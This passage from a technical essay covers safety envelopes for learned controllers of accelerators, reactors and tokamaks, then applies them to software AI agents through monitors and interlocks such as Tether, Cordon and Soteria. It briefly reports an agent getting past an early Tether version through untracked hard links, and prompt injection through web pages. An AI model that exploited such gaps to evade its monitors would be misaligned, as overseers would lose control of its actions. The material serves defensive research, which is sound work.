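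According to Anzalone, none of the reinforcement-learning systems on real accelerators has a formal safety guarantee. They rely on penalties, resets and clipped commands, with the machine's interlocks as a backup.

### Counting breaches at the Paul Scherrer Institute

*Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) describes how a group at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland tried to tune HIPA, a proton accelerator with a beam power of 1.3 MW, without triggering the interlocks. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the measurements made so far and uses it to choose the next setting. It needs no training beforehand, and the model gives an uncertainty for each prediction.

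The aim was to reduce beam losses around the machine by adjusting up to 16 focusing magnets. The team took 224 signals that could stop the beam, mostly from loss monitors and from current and temperature sensors, and defined a constraint for each:

gᵢ(x) = [sᵢ(x) − Lᵢ]/Lᵢ,

where x is the list of magnet settings, sᵢ is the signal and Lᵢ is its limit. The tuner may try a setting only if the model's upper confidence bound on every gᵢ is below −τ, where τ is a safety margin. With a margin of 0.1, a signal predicted at 80% of its limit, give or take 5%, is acceptable. At 80% give or take 15% it isn't, because the upper bound is above 90%. The method treats settings as unsafe until nearby data suggest otherwise, and the recommended version moves no more than 10% of the allowed range in one step. Where a signal had a warning level below its interlock level, the team used the warning level as the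 limit.

The table compares this method with unconstrained Bayesian optimisation and with two standard search methods, Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES, neither of which accounts for the limits.

| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low beam current, 5 magnets | Nelder–Mead | Interlock at step 12 |
| Low beam current, 5 magnets | Bayesian, no constraints | Interlock at step 19 |
| Low beam current, 5 magnets | CMA-ES | Limit exceeded, no interlock |
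| Low beam current, 5 magnets | Bayesian, with constraints | No breach |
| Full beam current, 16 magnets | CMA-ES | Interlock after 50 steps |
| Full beam current, 16 magnets | Bayesian, constraints, one magnet at a time | Interlock after 110 steps |
| Full beam current, 16 magnets | Bayesian, constraints, all magnets together | No interlock in two runs |

A method designed to be safe triggered one of the four interlocks. That experiment used an earlier set-up that had no safety margin and merged all 224 signals into one constraint. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that the merged signal changed too abruptly for the model or that a noisy signal was very close to its limit. The safety guarantee depends on the model's assumptions about how smoothly losses change, which people choose. *Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics* (2023) adds that most violations happen early, when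 the model has few measurements.

HIPA's interlock stopped the beam before the computer could record the reading that triggered it. The protection worked but left the tuner without its most useful data. Unless someone marks the setting that caused the trip as unsafe, the model could propose a similar one.

### How reactors keep protection apart from control

In a fission reactor, neutrons split nuclei, which release more neutrons. The ordinary control system moves neutron-absorbing rods a little at a time to follow a power target. The reactor protection system has a much simpler job. It compares neutron levels, temperature, pressure and coolant flow with fixed limits, and shuts down the reactor (a scram) if any of them crosses its limit. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, it cuts the current that holds up the rods, which then fall into the core in two or three seconds. The rods also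 fall if the holding mechanism loses power.

Many plants have four protection channels and scram when any two of them detect a problem, so the channels fail to trigger a scram only if at least three miss it. If each channel misses one problem in 100, independently of the others, this happens about four times in a million. As with ITER's tiers, a shared fault would remove most of the benefit of having several channels.

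US rules allow control and protection to share a component, such as a sensor, only if its failure leaves a protection system that still meets every requirement. They also require the protection system to keep the fuel within its design limits after any single malfunction of the rod controls, such as an accidental withdrawal. The safety analysis therefore already assumes that whatever moves the rods can fail, which strengthens the case for allowing a learned controller to do it. That case is weaker if the same network also controls coolant flow and steam demand, because it could push several of these variables the wrong way at once, and an analysis of single malfunctions may not cover that.

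Rod speed also needs a limit. In uranium fuel, about 0.65% of the neutrons are delayed, appearing from a fraction of a second to about a minute after fission. As long as the chain reaction depends on them, power changes slowly enough for rods to control it. If the rods withdraw so far that the reaction can continue without the delayed neutrons, power can multiply in a small fraction of a second, before a scram takes effect.

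### Learned control of reactors

In July 2026, a reinforcement-learning model helped control the power of PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana (Idaho National Laboratory, *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor*, 2026). The team first adjusted the reactor's power remotely with an automatic digital control loop, then added the learned model to make the loop more autonomous. PUR-1's own safety systems kept full control throughout. A related Purdue project aims to validate semi-autonomous control on the same reactor (Chatzidakis, 2026).

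The other recent work is in simulation. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) trains a network to imitate a predictive controller for a reactor core that has to follow changes in electricity demand. The original controller respects strict limits inside the core but takes a lot of computing, so the copy is meant to be faster. Separating fast processes from slow ones improved the copy's compliance with the limits, but it lacks the original's guarantee because it doesn't check each command against the constraints. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) traces neural-network control of reactors back to the 1990s and cites several studies in which reinforcement-learning controllers followed power changes better than PID controllers with fixed settings.

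Most of the 94 commercial reactors in the US adopted AI tools in 2026, largely to search records and prepare paperwork, according to 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. The head of Atomic Canyon, which supplies one of these tools, expects people to keep making the operating decisions for a very long time.

Regulators have no separate rules for learned controllers. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) official told Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) that existing regulations are flexible enough for AI, but that it is harder to check whether a system's decisions can be explained. The NRC published joint principles with the British and Canadian regulators in 2024 and is now working with France and Germany on applying such principles in practice. In September 2026, it held a public workshop that covered progress on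 the regulatory and technical questions. Nuclear Engineering International reports that AI inside a safety system is expected to be fully tested before operation, including tests of software malfunctions and fail-safe behaviour. A learned controller outside the protection system, like the one on PUR-1, avoids the hardest part of meeting that expectation.

### What a scram leaves behind

A scram stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. A standard approximation for this decay heat, as a fraction of the earlier power, is

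P/P₀ ≈ 0.066[t⁻⁰·² − (t + T)⁻⁰·²],

where T is how long the reactor had been running and t is the time since shutdown, both in seconds. The table applies it after a year at full power to a large reactor producing 3,000 MW of heat and to one producing 10 kW, about the size of PUR-1.

| Time after scram | Share of full power | Large reactor | 10 kW reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 190 MW | 640 W |
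| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW | 110 W |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW | 47 W |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 4 MW | 14 W |

PUR-1 doesn't run continuously, so its real figures are lower still, and the pool of water around its core can absorb the heat. A scram therefore leaves it in a safe state. A large reactor needs pumps or natural circulation for days after a scram, and without cooling its fuel can melt even if the scram worked. The PUR-1 test is good evidence that a learned model can work under a protection system, but engineers can't infer from it how much of a power plant they could put under such a model.

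### How much room each plant can give

| Plant | Fast stop | How long it takes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | Beam dump | up to 0.27 ms | Energy in the magnets |
| Power reactor | Scram | 2 to 3 s | Decay heat |
| ITER (planned) | Pellet injection | 20 to 30 ms to arrive, then a current quench of 50 to 150 ms | Stress on the machine, possible runaway electrons |

A quick stop lets engineers set limits closer to the point of damage. If a dangerous quantity can rise no faster than r and the stop takes a time T, the interlock has to act at

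L − rT,

where L is the level that does damage. Below that threshold, a learned controller can do what it likes without breaking anything, provided the interlock works and the stop itself is harmless. A smaller accelerator can often meet both conditions with very simple equipment. The tuning system in *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering* (2026) checks the interlocks before each step, and if one trips, it automatically inserts a metal cup near the source to block the beam. A mistake there costs some beam time, which is why researchers at AWAKE and KARA could let networks learn by trial and error on the real machine.

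The constrained tuner that tripped HIPA did so once in 110 steps. One run gives a poor estimate of the rate, but a rate like that would be intolerable on ITER. If a learned controller there caused an unmitigated disruption once every 110 steps, it would take about 2,200 steps to use up the lifetime allowance of 20 that Sugihara gave for the older design. A learned controller for a machine like ITER therefore has to explore in a simulator.

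On a power reactor, a learned controller's authority should depend on the actuator. It could reasonably adjust the control rods within a fixed speed limit, because a scram can override it. It should have no authority over the cooling that the plant needs after a scram, because no quick action can make up for losing that cooling.

The LHC has the fastest stop of the three, but its stored energy still warrants caution. Anzalone describes a reinforcement-learning controller, tested only in simulation, for the LHC's tune, the number of sideways oscillations a proton makes per lap. When one of the 16 correcting magnets stuck, the conventional controller failed every test, while a learned one succeeded in a third of them. This is promising for fault handling, but on the real machine each failure in the other two-thirds could lead to a beam dump, which would depend on the kickers firing correctly.

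## Testing the envelope and judging whether it is good enough

If a learned controller explores only in a simulator, engineers need to know how far the simulated results carry over to the machine. They can start with tests that can't damage anything and proceed in stages, from replaying old data to simulation, timing tests, injected faults, a forced trip, a short live window and then wider use.

### Old recordings and simulated plasmas

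Replay feeds the sensor readings from old discharges to the new software. It finds crashes, unit errors and commands outside the permitted range. It also fairly tests a monitor that doesn't act on the plasma, because the monitor would have received the same readings during the original discharge. But a controller's commands can't change the recorded readings. If the network requests 100 V where the old controller sent 50 V, the next reading still reflects the 50 V, so after the first step the network is responding to a plasma it doesn't control.

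The recording must also contain the signals that the controller will receive during a discharge. Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, used about 18,000 old DIII-D discharges to train a network to control how fast the plasma rotates at each depth. The training data contained smooth profiles reconstructed after each discharge, but on the machine the network had to use a noisier real-time estimate. The team had tried training on the real-time estimates, but they were too noisy for the model to learn well.

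In a closed-loop simulation, the network's commands change the simulated plasma, which then produces the next readings. This can reveal oscillations and slow drifts that replay can't. But if engineers test the network only in the simulator it was trained in, they won't find that simulator's errors. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a shape controller for DIII-D in one simulator and ran it in an independent one that connects directly to the machine's plasma control system. They also used it to make two changes to the plasma's shape on DIII-D itself.

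Simulated tests should include the edges of the operating range. In the training simulator, the average shape error was 2.0 cm for a shape left out of training, but 5.2 cm for a shape with the X-point as far out as it goes, where the power supplies were close to their voltage limit.

### Timing on the control computer

A network that works in simulation can still fail if its commands arrive late. The timing test has to run on the computer that will control the plasma, with all its other programs running, and record the slowest cycle as well as the average. The EXL-50U disruption predictor took longer than 1 ms in only 3 of 10,000 measurements, but at that rate a program that runs every millisecond would be late about once every three seconds.

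Checking that data arrive correctly is easier than checking that they always arrive on time. *A packet-level digital hardware twin for commissioning megahertz diagnostic edge AI* (2026) describes a software imitation of the path from a fast plasma sensor to a control system. In one test, all 20 data packets sent over a network connection within a single computer arrived intact. According to the paper, this doesn't establish real-time performance. The simulated plasma response was also deliberately crude, designed only to push the software through its control states.

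### Injected faults and ITER's simulator

The next stage is to introduce faults deliberately. During training, Sorokin and colleagues disabled each of 114 magnetic sensors with a probability of 30%, so about 34 were typically off. The same sensors stayed off for the whole run, and the software replaced each missing reading with that sensor's average value. This prepares the network for sensors that operators know are broken before the discharge. It doesn't cover sensors that fail during the discharge or send plausible but wrong values, so those faults need separate tests.

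Tests also need to cover actuator faults. When Sonker and colleagues tried their network on DIII-D, both the microwave sources and the neutral beams had problems that the team calls common.

ITER's simulator is a good model for this stage. Walker, Ambrosino and colleagues write in *A simulation environment for ITER PCS development* that ITER needs it partly because some kinds of control have to perform ten times better than on existing tokamaks. *Progress in Development of the ITER Plasma Control System Simulation Platform* describes the simulator as the primary test environment for the machine's control system.

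Slides by Humphreys and colleagues show the simulator's main parts. One part simulates the plant, with separate modules for the plasma, the sensors and the actuators. Another simulates the plasma control system, and a further module represents the central interlock. An event generator and an event injector introduce problems, such as a growing instability or a failed power supply. Engineers can then check whether the control system detects the event, correctly decides that it matters, ranks it against other events and chooses the right action.

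An example in the 2016 design review slides would make a demanding test. Vertical control is failing, and the control system has prepared a mitigation plan in which three injectors fire at once to protect the wall from heat and five more fire 15 ms later to prevent runaway electrons. Two of the five fail. The control system receives their status and switches to a plan that fires two replacements at 18 ms, which leaves it 3 ms to react. To exercise this switch, a test would have to include the injector failures as well as the loss of vertical control.

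ITER's planners also intend to simulate each discharge before running it, including the expected responses to faults. A learned controller could go through the same check with the exact targets and limits planned for that day. Injecting faults into the simulation can show that the planned responses work together, but only for the faults someone thought to include, and only as far as the simulated plasma behaves like the real one.

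### A forced trip and a short live window

A protection system that has never acted is untested, even after many successful discharges, so engineers have to trigger it deliberately. They can start by testing only its logic. Before a 2018 campaign on Wendelstein 7-X, a German fusion experiment that is not a tokamak, engineers tested new safety software on simulated plant hardware. *Simulation System for the Wendelstein 7-X Safety Control System* (2018) reports about 1,300 input signals and 700 outputs. Testing each input alone takes about 1,300 trials, but testing every pair would take about 844,000, so engineers have to choose the combinations that matter.

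Such a test can't show that a real breaker opens or a real valve closes. To check that, the team has to trip the machine itself, first without plasma and then in a discharge with little energy. Temporarily lowering a threshold, as the current-limit team did on TCV, lets the controller reach it while the hardware is still far from being damaged. Lowering the threshold can also force a handover to the fallback controller.

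The network controls the live plasma only after that, and only for a short window. This is the first test with the real plasma, sensor noise and delays, but it covers only the conditions of that day. Test time is also easy to lose. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* reports that some of the controller's capabilities were tested only in simulation because of limited time on TCV and unexpected hardware problems. Use should then widen one condition at a time, such as the length of the window, the plasma current or the plasma shape, so that the team can tell which change caused a failure.

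### What a simulator score leaves out

Two projects from 2026 have made it much easier to compare plasma controllers without a tokamak. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion*, Bao, Sonker and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called RL4F from DIII-D recordings. They trained 25 networks to predict how the plasma changes over each 20 ms, then used them together as a simulated tokamak, both to generate training data for the controllers and to test them. The controllers set the beams, microwaves and gas to make profiles of rotation, density, temperature and pressure follow their targets.

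No method was best at everything. RAMBO had the smallest error on rotation, but its error was 2.3 times the best method's on density and 3.4 times on temperature. Sina Tech's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器？* (2026) reports the same pattern in a later version with six tasks, which was accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

Rankings can also change with the test. Sonker and colleagues had already compared many of the methods in RL4F on rotation control, but they used three simulated discharges instead of 300 and prepared the training data differently. A method called MOPO came 12th of 13 in their comparison but third of 12 on RL4F's rotation task. Another, MOBILE, came third in their comparison but last on RL4F's task. An engineer who chose a controller by its score in one table could have picked a method that ranked near the bottom of the other.

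Each RL4F result comes from 3,000 simulated runs, but the score measures only tracking error. The data come from the steady part of each discharge, with outliers removed, and the test averages the predictions of the 25 networks, which smooths out their disagreements. A command that would disrupt a real plasma could therefore still earn a good score, so the 3,000 runs do not establish an upper limit on the disruption rate.

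Sonker and colleagues tested a network on DIII-D that had followed its targets well in the learned simulator. In the real discharge, it adjusted the actuators in sensible directions when the target changed, but the rotation stayed offset from the target. They attribute the difference mainly to the noisier real-time profiles and add that the simulator had no actuator delays. At one point the rotation near the centre jumped, and they couldn't find the cause. The machine had also changed so much over the decade of training data that repeating an old discharge's commands would no longer reproduce it.

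In the second project, AI agents wrote the controller. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) describes PRAXIST, in which groups of agents write programs, test them and pass the results to the next group. One task was to control a simulated plasma similar to those in MAST-U, a compact British tokamak. The benchmark has 15 runs of 50 ms, or 1,500 control steps in all.

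| Controller | Steps survived | Runs completed | Error over full runs | Error over equal periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 1,039 | 4 of 15 | 4.89 | 4.89 |
| Conventional style | 1,222 | 11 of 15 | 4.42 | 2.99 |
| Written by agents | 1,264 | 10 of 15 | 4.65 | 2.86 |

Which controller looks better depends on the measure used. The error over full runs is misleadingly low for a controller that loses the plasma early, because its run ends before the difficult later steps. Li and colleagues therefore also compared all three controllers over the period that the plasma survived without feedback. None met the benchmark's standard for an acceptable result. Both feedback controllers also received the true plasma position and shape from the simulator, which no real tokamak can supply. In a later round of the same project, the plasma survived for up to 1,481 steps, but the errors over full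 runs were larger.

The agents' explanations also needed testing. Early results suggested that the controller depended on having identified which way each coil moved the plasma. When the agents later reversed half of those directions at random and kept everything else the same, the controller lasted 297 steps instead of 298.

In another PRAXIST task, a controller landed a simulated rocket in all 12,288 of its final tests. A larger check of 122,880 starting positions and speeds then found two failures. That failure rate is very low, but it was measured in one fixed simulator with perfect measurements. A million more runs would estimate the rate in that simulator more precisely, but they would not reveal errors in its physics.

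### How many clean discharges are enough

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of discharges, independently each time. The chance of n discharges without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Discharges without a failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
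| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

These are the best cases. If one discharge fails, a bound of 0.1% takes about 4,700 discharges instead of 3,000.

Consecutive discharges are also not fully independent. Those on the same day share the condition of the wall, the sensor calibration and usually the planned plasma, so a fault that is absent from the first is likely to be absent from the second. A rough correction divides the number of discharges by

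1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of discharges per day and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same day. With 30 discharges a day and a correlation of only 0.1, 3,000 discharges count as about 770, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. If all the discharges on a day always succeeded or failed together, 3,000 would count as 100, and the bound would be 3%.

Even a perfect test record covers only the kind of plasma tested. On EXL-50U, the conventional controller can usually keep a plasma that touches the wall within millimetres of its target, but Xing and colleagues report that plasmas with an X-point commonly keep oscillating by about 5 cm. Hundreds of successful tests on wall-touching plasmas would therefore be weak evidence that a controller can handle X-point plasmas.

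How much a run of clean discharges shows also depends on the normal failure rate. At the 38% disruption rate in the EXL-50U survey, ten discharges without a disruption would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. But the network there controlled each plasma for only a fraction of a second, so 38% is far too high a baseline. Humphreys and colleagues report that experience and better control cut the disruption rate of one type of DIII-D discharge from 10–15% to below 1–2%. At 2%, an ordinary controller would get through ten discharges without a disruption 82% of the time, so ten clean discharges with a network would hardly show that the network was as good.

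Strictly speaking, changing the network restarts the count, which is awkward for teams that retrain every week. The envelope changes less often, so its record can build up over several networks, but what matters in that record is how often the envelope had to act. If the fallback never took over in 3,000 discharges, they provide no evidence of how reliably it takes over. Fifty-nine forced handovers without a failure would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 5%, provided they covered the situations the fallback is meant to handle.

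### Integrity levels and ITER's fast interlocks

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable systems that protect people or equipment, and defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level limits the rate of dangerous failures, meaning those that stop the protection from working, if the protection works continuously or often, and the chance that it fails when needed if it rarely has to act.

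| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.001% to 0.01% |

ITER applies the standard to its interlocks, with levels named 3IL-2 and 3IL-3 as its equivalents of SIL 2 and SIL 3. *Implementation of ITER Fast Plant Interlock System Using FPGAs with cRIO*, by Barrera, Ruiz and colleagues, describes a fast design with two sets of electronics running in parallel. Each reading comes through three inputs, and the logic accepts the value that at least two agree on. The system also checks its own input and output modules. It responds to an analogue signal in 41 to 89 microseconds.

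The team calculated about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or one in roughly 8,600 years, which is 13% of the SIL 3 limit. This rate is too low to confirm by observation, because demonstrating even the SIL 3 limit with 95% confidence would take about 3,400 years of failure-free operation on a single unit. The team instead listed the ways each component can fail and combined the rates. The figure leaves out the plant's sensors and actuators, which are not part of the interlock system.

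A component failure rate also does not account for a wrong threshold or a programming error. The standard addresses these through the development process, with written requirements and checks at every stage. This was difficult even for ordinary logic. García Siguero, Carpeño and colleagues (2022) explain in *Verification and Validation of ITER Interlock System Fast Architecture* that ITER chose a commercial device with a chip that is programmed in a high-level language, so the project needed its own method to check the logic that the tools generate. According to Barrera, Karkinsky and colleagues, the standard was not written with graphical languages of this kind in mind.

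A neural network is much further from meeting the standard. Its weights don't correspond to written requirements that a reviewer could check one by one. Exhaustive testing is possible only for tiny networks. The EXL-50U height controller has a single input, so an engineer could run it on all 65,536 values of a 16-bit reading and list every voltage it can request. The TCV network has 92 sensor inputs, which would give about 5 × 10²⁷ combinations even if each could take only two values. Even a complete list of voltages wouldn't prove that the plasma stays under control.

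It is more practical to certify only the layer around the network and assume that the network may fail at any time. If the network loses control once in 100 discharges and the protection misses one such event in 1,000, the machine goes unprotected once in 100,000 discharges. If the network loses control ten times as often, the protection must miss only one event in 10,000 to keep the same overall rate.

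The certified layer must not itself rely on a neural network. The EXL-50U disruption predictor missed 18% of disruptions, while even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, requires protection to miss fewer than 10% of the events it must handle. A learned predictor can still add early warnings, but fixed thresholds and separate logic should supply the protection engineers rely on.

### When two layers fail together

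Suppose two protection layers each miss 5% of dangerous events. If their failures are independent, both miss the same event in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause that defeats both. The shared part is 0.5% of events, and each layer misses another 4.5% separately. Together they miss about

0.5% + (4.5%)² ≈ 0.7%,

nearly three times as many. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

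Adding a third layer with the same weakness would lower the total only to 0.51%, whereas a third independent layer would have cut the original 0.25% to 0.0125%. Removing the shared cause is more useful. Halving it lowers the total for two layers to 0.45%, while halving both layers' separate failures lowers it only to 0.55%.

Testing each layer alone can't show whether their failures overlap, because each misses 5% of faults either way. The team has to inject the same faults into both layers and count how often both miss. In 1,000 trials, it would expect two or three joint misses if the layers failed independently and seven if they shared a tenth of their failures, so it could easily overlook the difference in a small test.

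The likeliest shared causes are easier to find by inspection:

- **Sensors.** A network and its fallback often read the same magnetic probes.
- **Clocks and hardware.** Karkinsky and colleagues describe ITER's two pulse-termination units as the same model of equipment, synchronised to one central time network. The design tolerates one unit losing the time, but a fault in the central time or in that model could affect both. Extensive checks of its fault tolerance are still to come.
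- **Models.** An underestimated growth rate can make a safety filter and the switch to the fallback both act too late.
- **Training data.** A controller and a predictor trained only on the steady part of old discharges will both lack experience of ramp-downs.

### An acceptance checklist

Before a learned controller goes into regular use, the team should be able to confirm each of these points:

1. The network, limits and thresholds are the exact versions that went through the tests, and any change triggers new tests of whatever it affects.
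2. The controller has worked in a simulator that played no part in its training, at the edges of the operating range, and the results include losses of control as well as tracking errors.
3. The slowest cycle on the real control computer, under full load, meets the deadline.
4. Every sensor and actuator fault on the team's list leads to the planned response, including sensors that fail mid-discharge or send plausible wrong values.
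5. The real interlock and fallback have acted on demand often enough to support the miss rate that the team assumes for them.
6. The live record states the number of discharges, days, plasma types and seconds of control, with an upper bound on the failure rate.
7. The team has listed everything that two protection layers share and has tested both layers on the same faults.
8. The protection still works if the network sends the worst commands that its limits allow.

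## Applying the same design to AI agents that act through software

An AI agent is a language-model system that acts through software tools, such as a command line, a database or an email account. For example, an agent might maintain the servers of an online shop. When customers can't pay, it reads the logs, looks for the cause, changes a setting or reinstalls an older version of a program, and tells the staff what it did. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks of this kind, built around real open-source applications, and agents took an average of 68 steps per attempt. According to *SRE-Marathon* (2026), agents on an earlier benchmark found the cause in up to 72.6% of cases and relieved the problem in up to 78.5%. Newer models probably do better, but a repair can also disrupt parts of the service that were working.

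Each part of a tokamak's envelope has a rough counterpart for this agent.

| Tokamak | Server agent |
|---|---|
| Command limits | Permissions and spending caps |
| Recovery to a safe state | Staged changes and a saved earlier version |
| Fallback controller | A simple rollback procedure, or an engineer on call |
| Disruption predictor | A monitor that judges whether the next action looks harmful |
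| Interlock | Software outside the model that can block an action or revoke access |

Researchers have built versions of all these parts, but most of the evidence comes from benchmarks rather than live company systems. Delay is less of a problem than in a tokamak, where an unstable plasma keeps moving while a computer checks a command. An agent's command does nothing until the surrounding software executes it. If payments are down, customers still can't pay during the check, but a delay of several seconds rarely makes recovery impossible.

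### Limits on commands and spending

The simplest limits are permissions. Engineers can give the agent an account that can restart the payment program but can't read customer records. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small programming language for rules that depend on circumstances. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. For example, when the server agent is about to run a command, a rule could check whether the command deletes files outside a temporary folder. If it does, the software can stop the agent, ask a person, run a preset action instead or make the model reconsider. Checking the conditions took about 3 ms in coding tasks that lasted 25 seconds on average.

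The team tested AgentSpec on 750 instructions to do something risky, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The rules caught about 91% of cases outside two categories in which the code didn't contain the intended fault. Reviewers let 58 of the flagged programs run because the code was harmless. In a separate test with simulated household robots, the rules prevented every hazardous task and lowered success on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%.

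However, the researchers had written the coding rules from descriptions of the same risks. When a language model wrote the rules from a tenth of the examples, they caught 87% of the remaining risky code. Some were too narrow, such as a rule against deleting critical configuration files that covered only the files named in its examples.

Limits on single actions also leave room for many small ones. Suppose the server agent may rent extra computers for up to $100 per request. Over 68 steps, it could spend $6,800 without breaking that limit, much as twenty permitted commands lost the plasma in the earlier example. A daily cap prevents this. If the agent has already spent s today and asks to spend v more, the software allows the request only if

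s + v ≤ c,

where c is the cap. At $500 a day, the sixth $100 request fails.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that software can enforce a spending cap exactly, as long as it detects every payment and has a trustworthy clock. The same is true of a rule that the agent may send nothing after the user withdraws access. In both cases, a finite record of actions is enough to show that the next one would break the rule. But no check before each action can guarantee that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, because the agent may stop after paying. A spending cap is easier to set than a limit on plasma position because payments add up, with no growth rate to estimate.

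### An interlock that checks effects

Reading a command doesn't always reveal what it will do. One short line can start a script that deletes files or sends data across the network. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, therefore built a system that tries out each command before deciding whether to keep the result:

1. Tether runs the command in a disposable layer over the real file system and holds any network request at a local relay.
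2. It records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into basic actions such as read, copy, delete and upload.
3. A policy program outside the language model checks these actions.
4. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

The policy program also keeps a sensitivity label for each file and applies that label to any other file the agent copies the contents into. Suppose the server agent uploads a public status report to an outside website, which the policy allows. The agent then copies a confidential list of servers into the report and runs the same upload command. The policy now blocks the command because the report carries the list's label.

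The policy has 24 rules. A computer-checked proof shows that no sequence of allowed actions, however long, can break any of seven guarantees, one of which is that data labelled secret never reaches an outside computer. The team replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of system administration and software engineering, and compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code that uses a language model to judge each action.

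| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 3.5% |

The perfect score covers only harm that Tether's tracing can follow. Between 22% and 28% of the runs in the two benchmarks required a judgement about content, such as whether a permitted edit to a program was malicious. Tether also can't yet track what happens inside databases or background programs, which a server agent uses constantly, so it has to block them or ask a person. The team refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks, so false alarms will probably be more common elsewhere.

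The proof covers the policy but not the translation of system calls into actions. In tests, an agent instructed to get past an early version of Tether succeeded in 40% of its attacks. The team found gaps such as untracked hard links, which give a file a second name. After three rounds of testing and repair, no attack succeeded.

*ActGov* (2026) also places the decision outside the model. Its monitor computes a verdict from a short record of the proposed action and its context, without using the whole conversation. So an instruction hidden in a web page may change what the agent proposes, but it can't change the rules the monitor applies.

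### Staging changes so that they can be undone

Tether decides after each command, but some harm becomes clear only over a whole task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent investigating an outage much like the shop's. The agent reads logs that happen to contain an access key, summarises them and prepares a message to the engineers on call. Each step is routine, but together they could reveal the key.

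Cordon makes file changes in a shadow copy and queues outgoing messages. It also records where each result came from, so it can trace the message through the summary to the logs even if the key no longer appears word for word. It checks the whole task before anything takes permanent effect, then either releases everything or discards everything. In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every violation in time, while the team's versions of existing defences stopped 14. Undoing changes took a median of 4.17 ms. By the same calculation as for clean discharges, the true miss rate could still be as high as 6% after 45 successes.

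A plasma can recover if it hasn't drifted too far, while a server can be restored if someone saved its earlier state and the effects haven't spread beyond the company's systems. An agent can change a thousand settings and restore them all from a copy, but it can't recall a sent email, so Cordon can only delay sending one. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on long-running agents and found only 27 with any form of rollback. Even fewer had a way to undo an outside effect, such as a payment.

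Staging also suits some jobs better than others. The server agent can prepare a new configuration file in a shadow copy, but it can't tell whether the change lets customers pay until the new configuration handles real payments. For a repair like that, the company can first apply the change to a small share of traffic and keep the old version running alongside it.

### Who takes over after a block

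The simplest fallback for the server agent is a fixed procedure that restores the last working version. It only helps if a recent change caused the problem. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), engineers used rollback in 15.2% of incidents, so most needed some other remedy. *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes a sequence of automatic recovery, then investigation by AI, then an alert to a person. It also describes deliberately introducing faults to check that these safeguards work.

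As in Simplex, the fallback has to take over while it can still recover the system, and a person taking over also needs time to understand the situation. Attempts in Fu and colleagues' tests averaged 4 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Nobody can review that much text during an outage, so the engineer needs a short, automatically generated list of what the agent changed and how to undo each change.

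Sometimes the agent itself can continue if it knows which steps it can still take. He, Desai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Soteria* that blocking an unsafe action can leave an agent with no way to proceed, especially if its earlier actions have changed something. Their system makes the agent first write a plan as a chart of steps, with conditions for moving between them. A verifier checks that each tool will receive valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck and that every route follows the company's rules. If the shop required a backup before any database change, for example, the verifier would reject a plan with a route that skipped it. During the task, a separate monitor blocks forbidden actions, and the plan shows the agent which steps remain available.

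The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model tested. A task counts as successful only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

| Tasks | Best other method | Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Online retail | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files, documents and command line | 11.6% | 18.6% |

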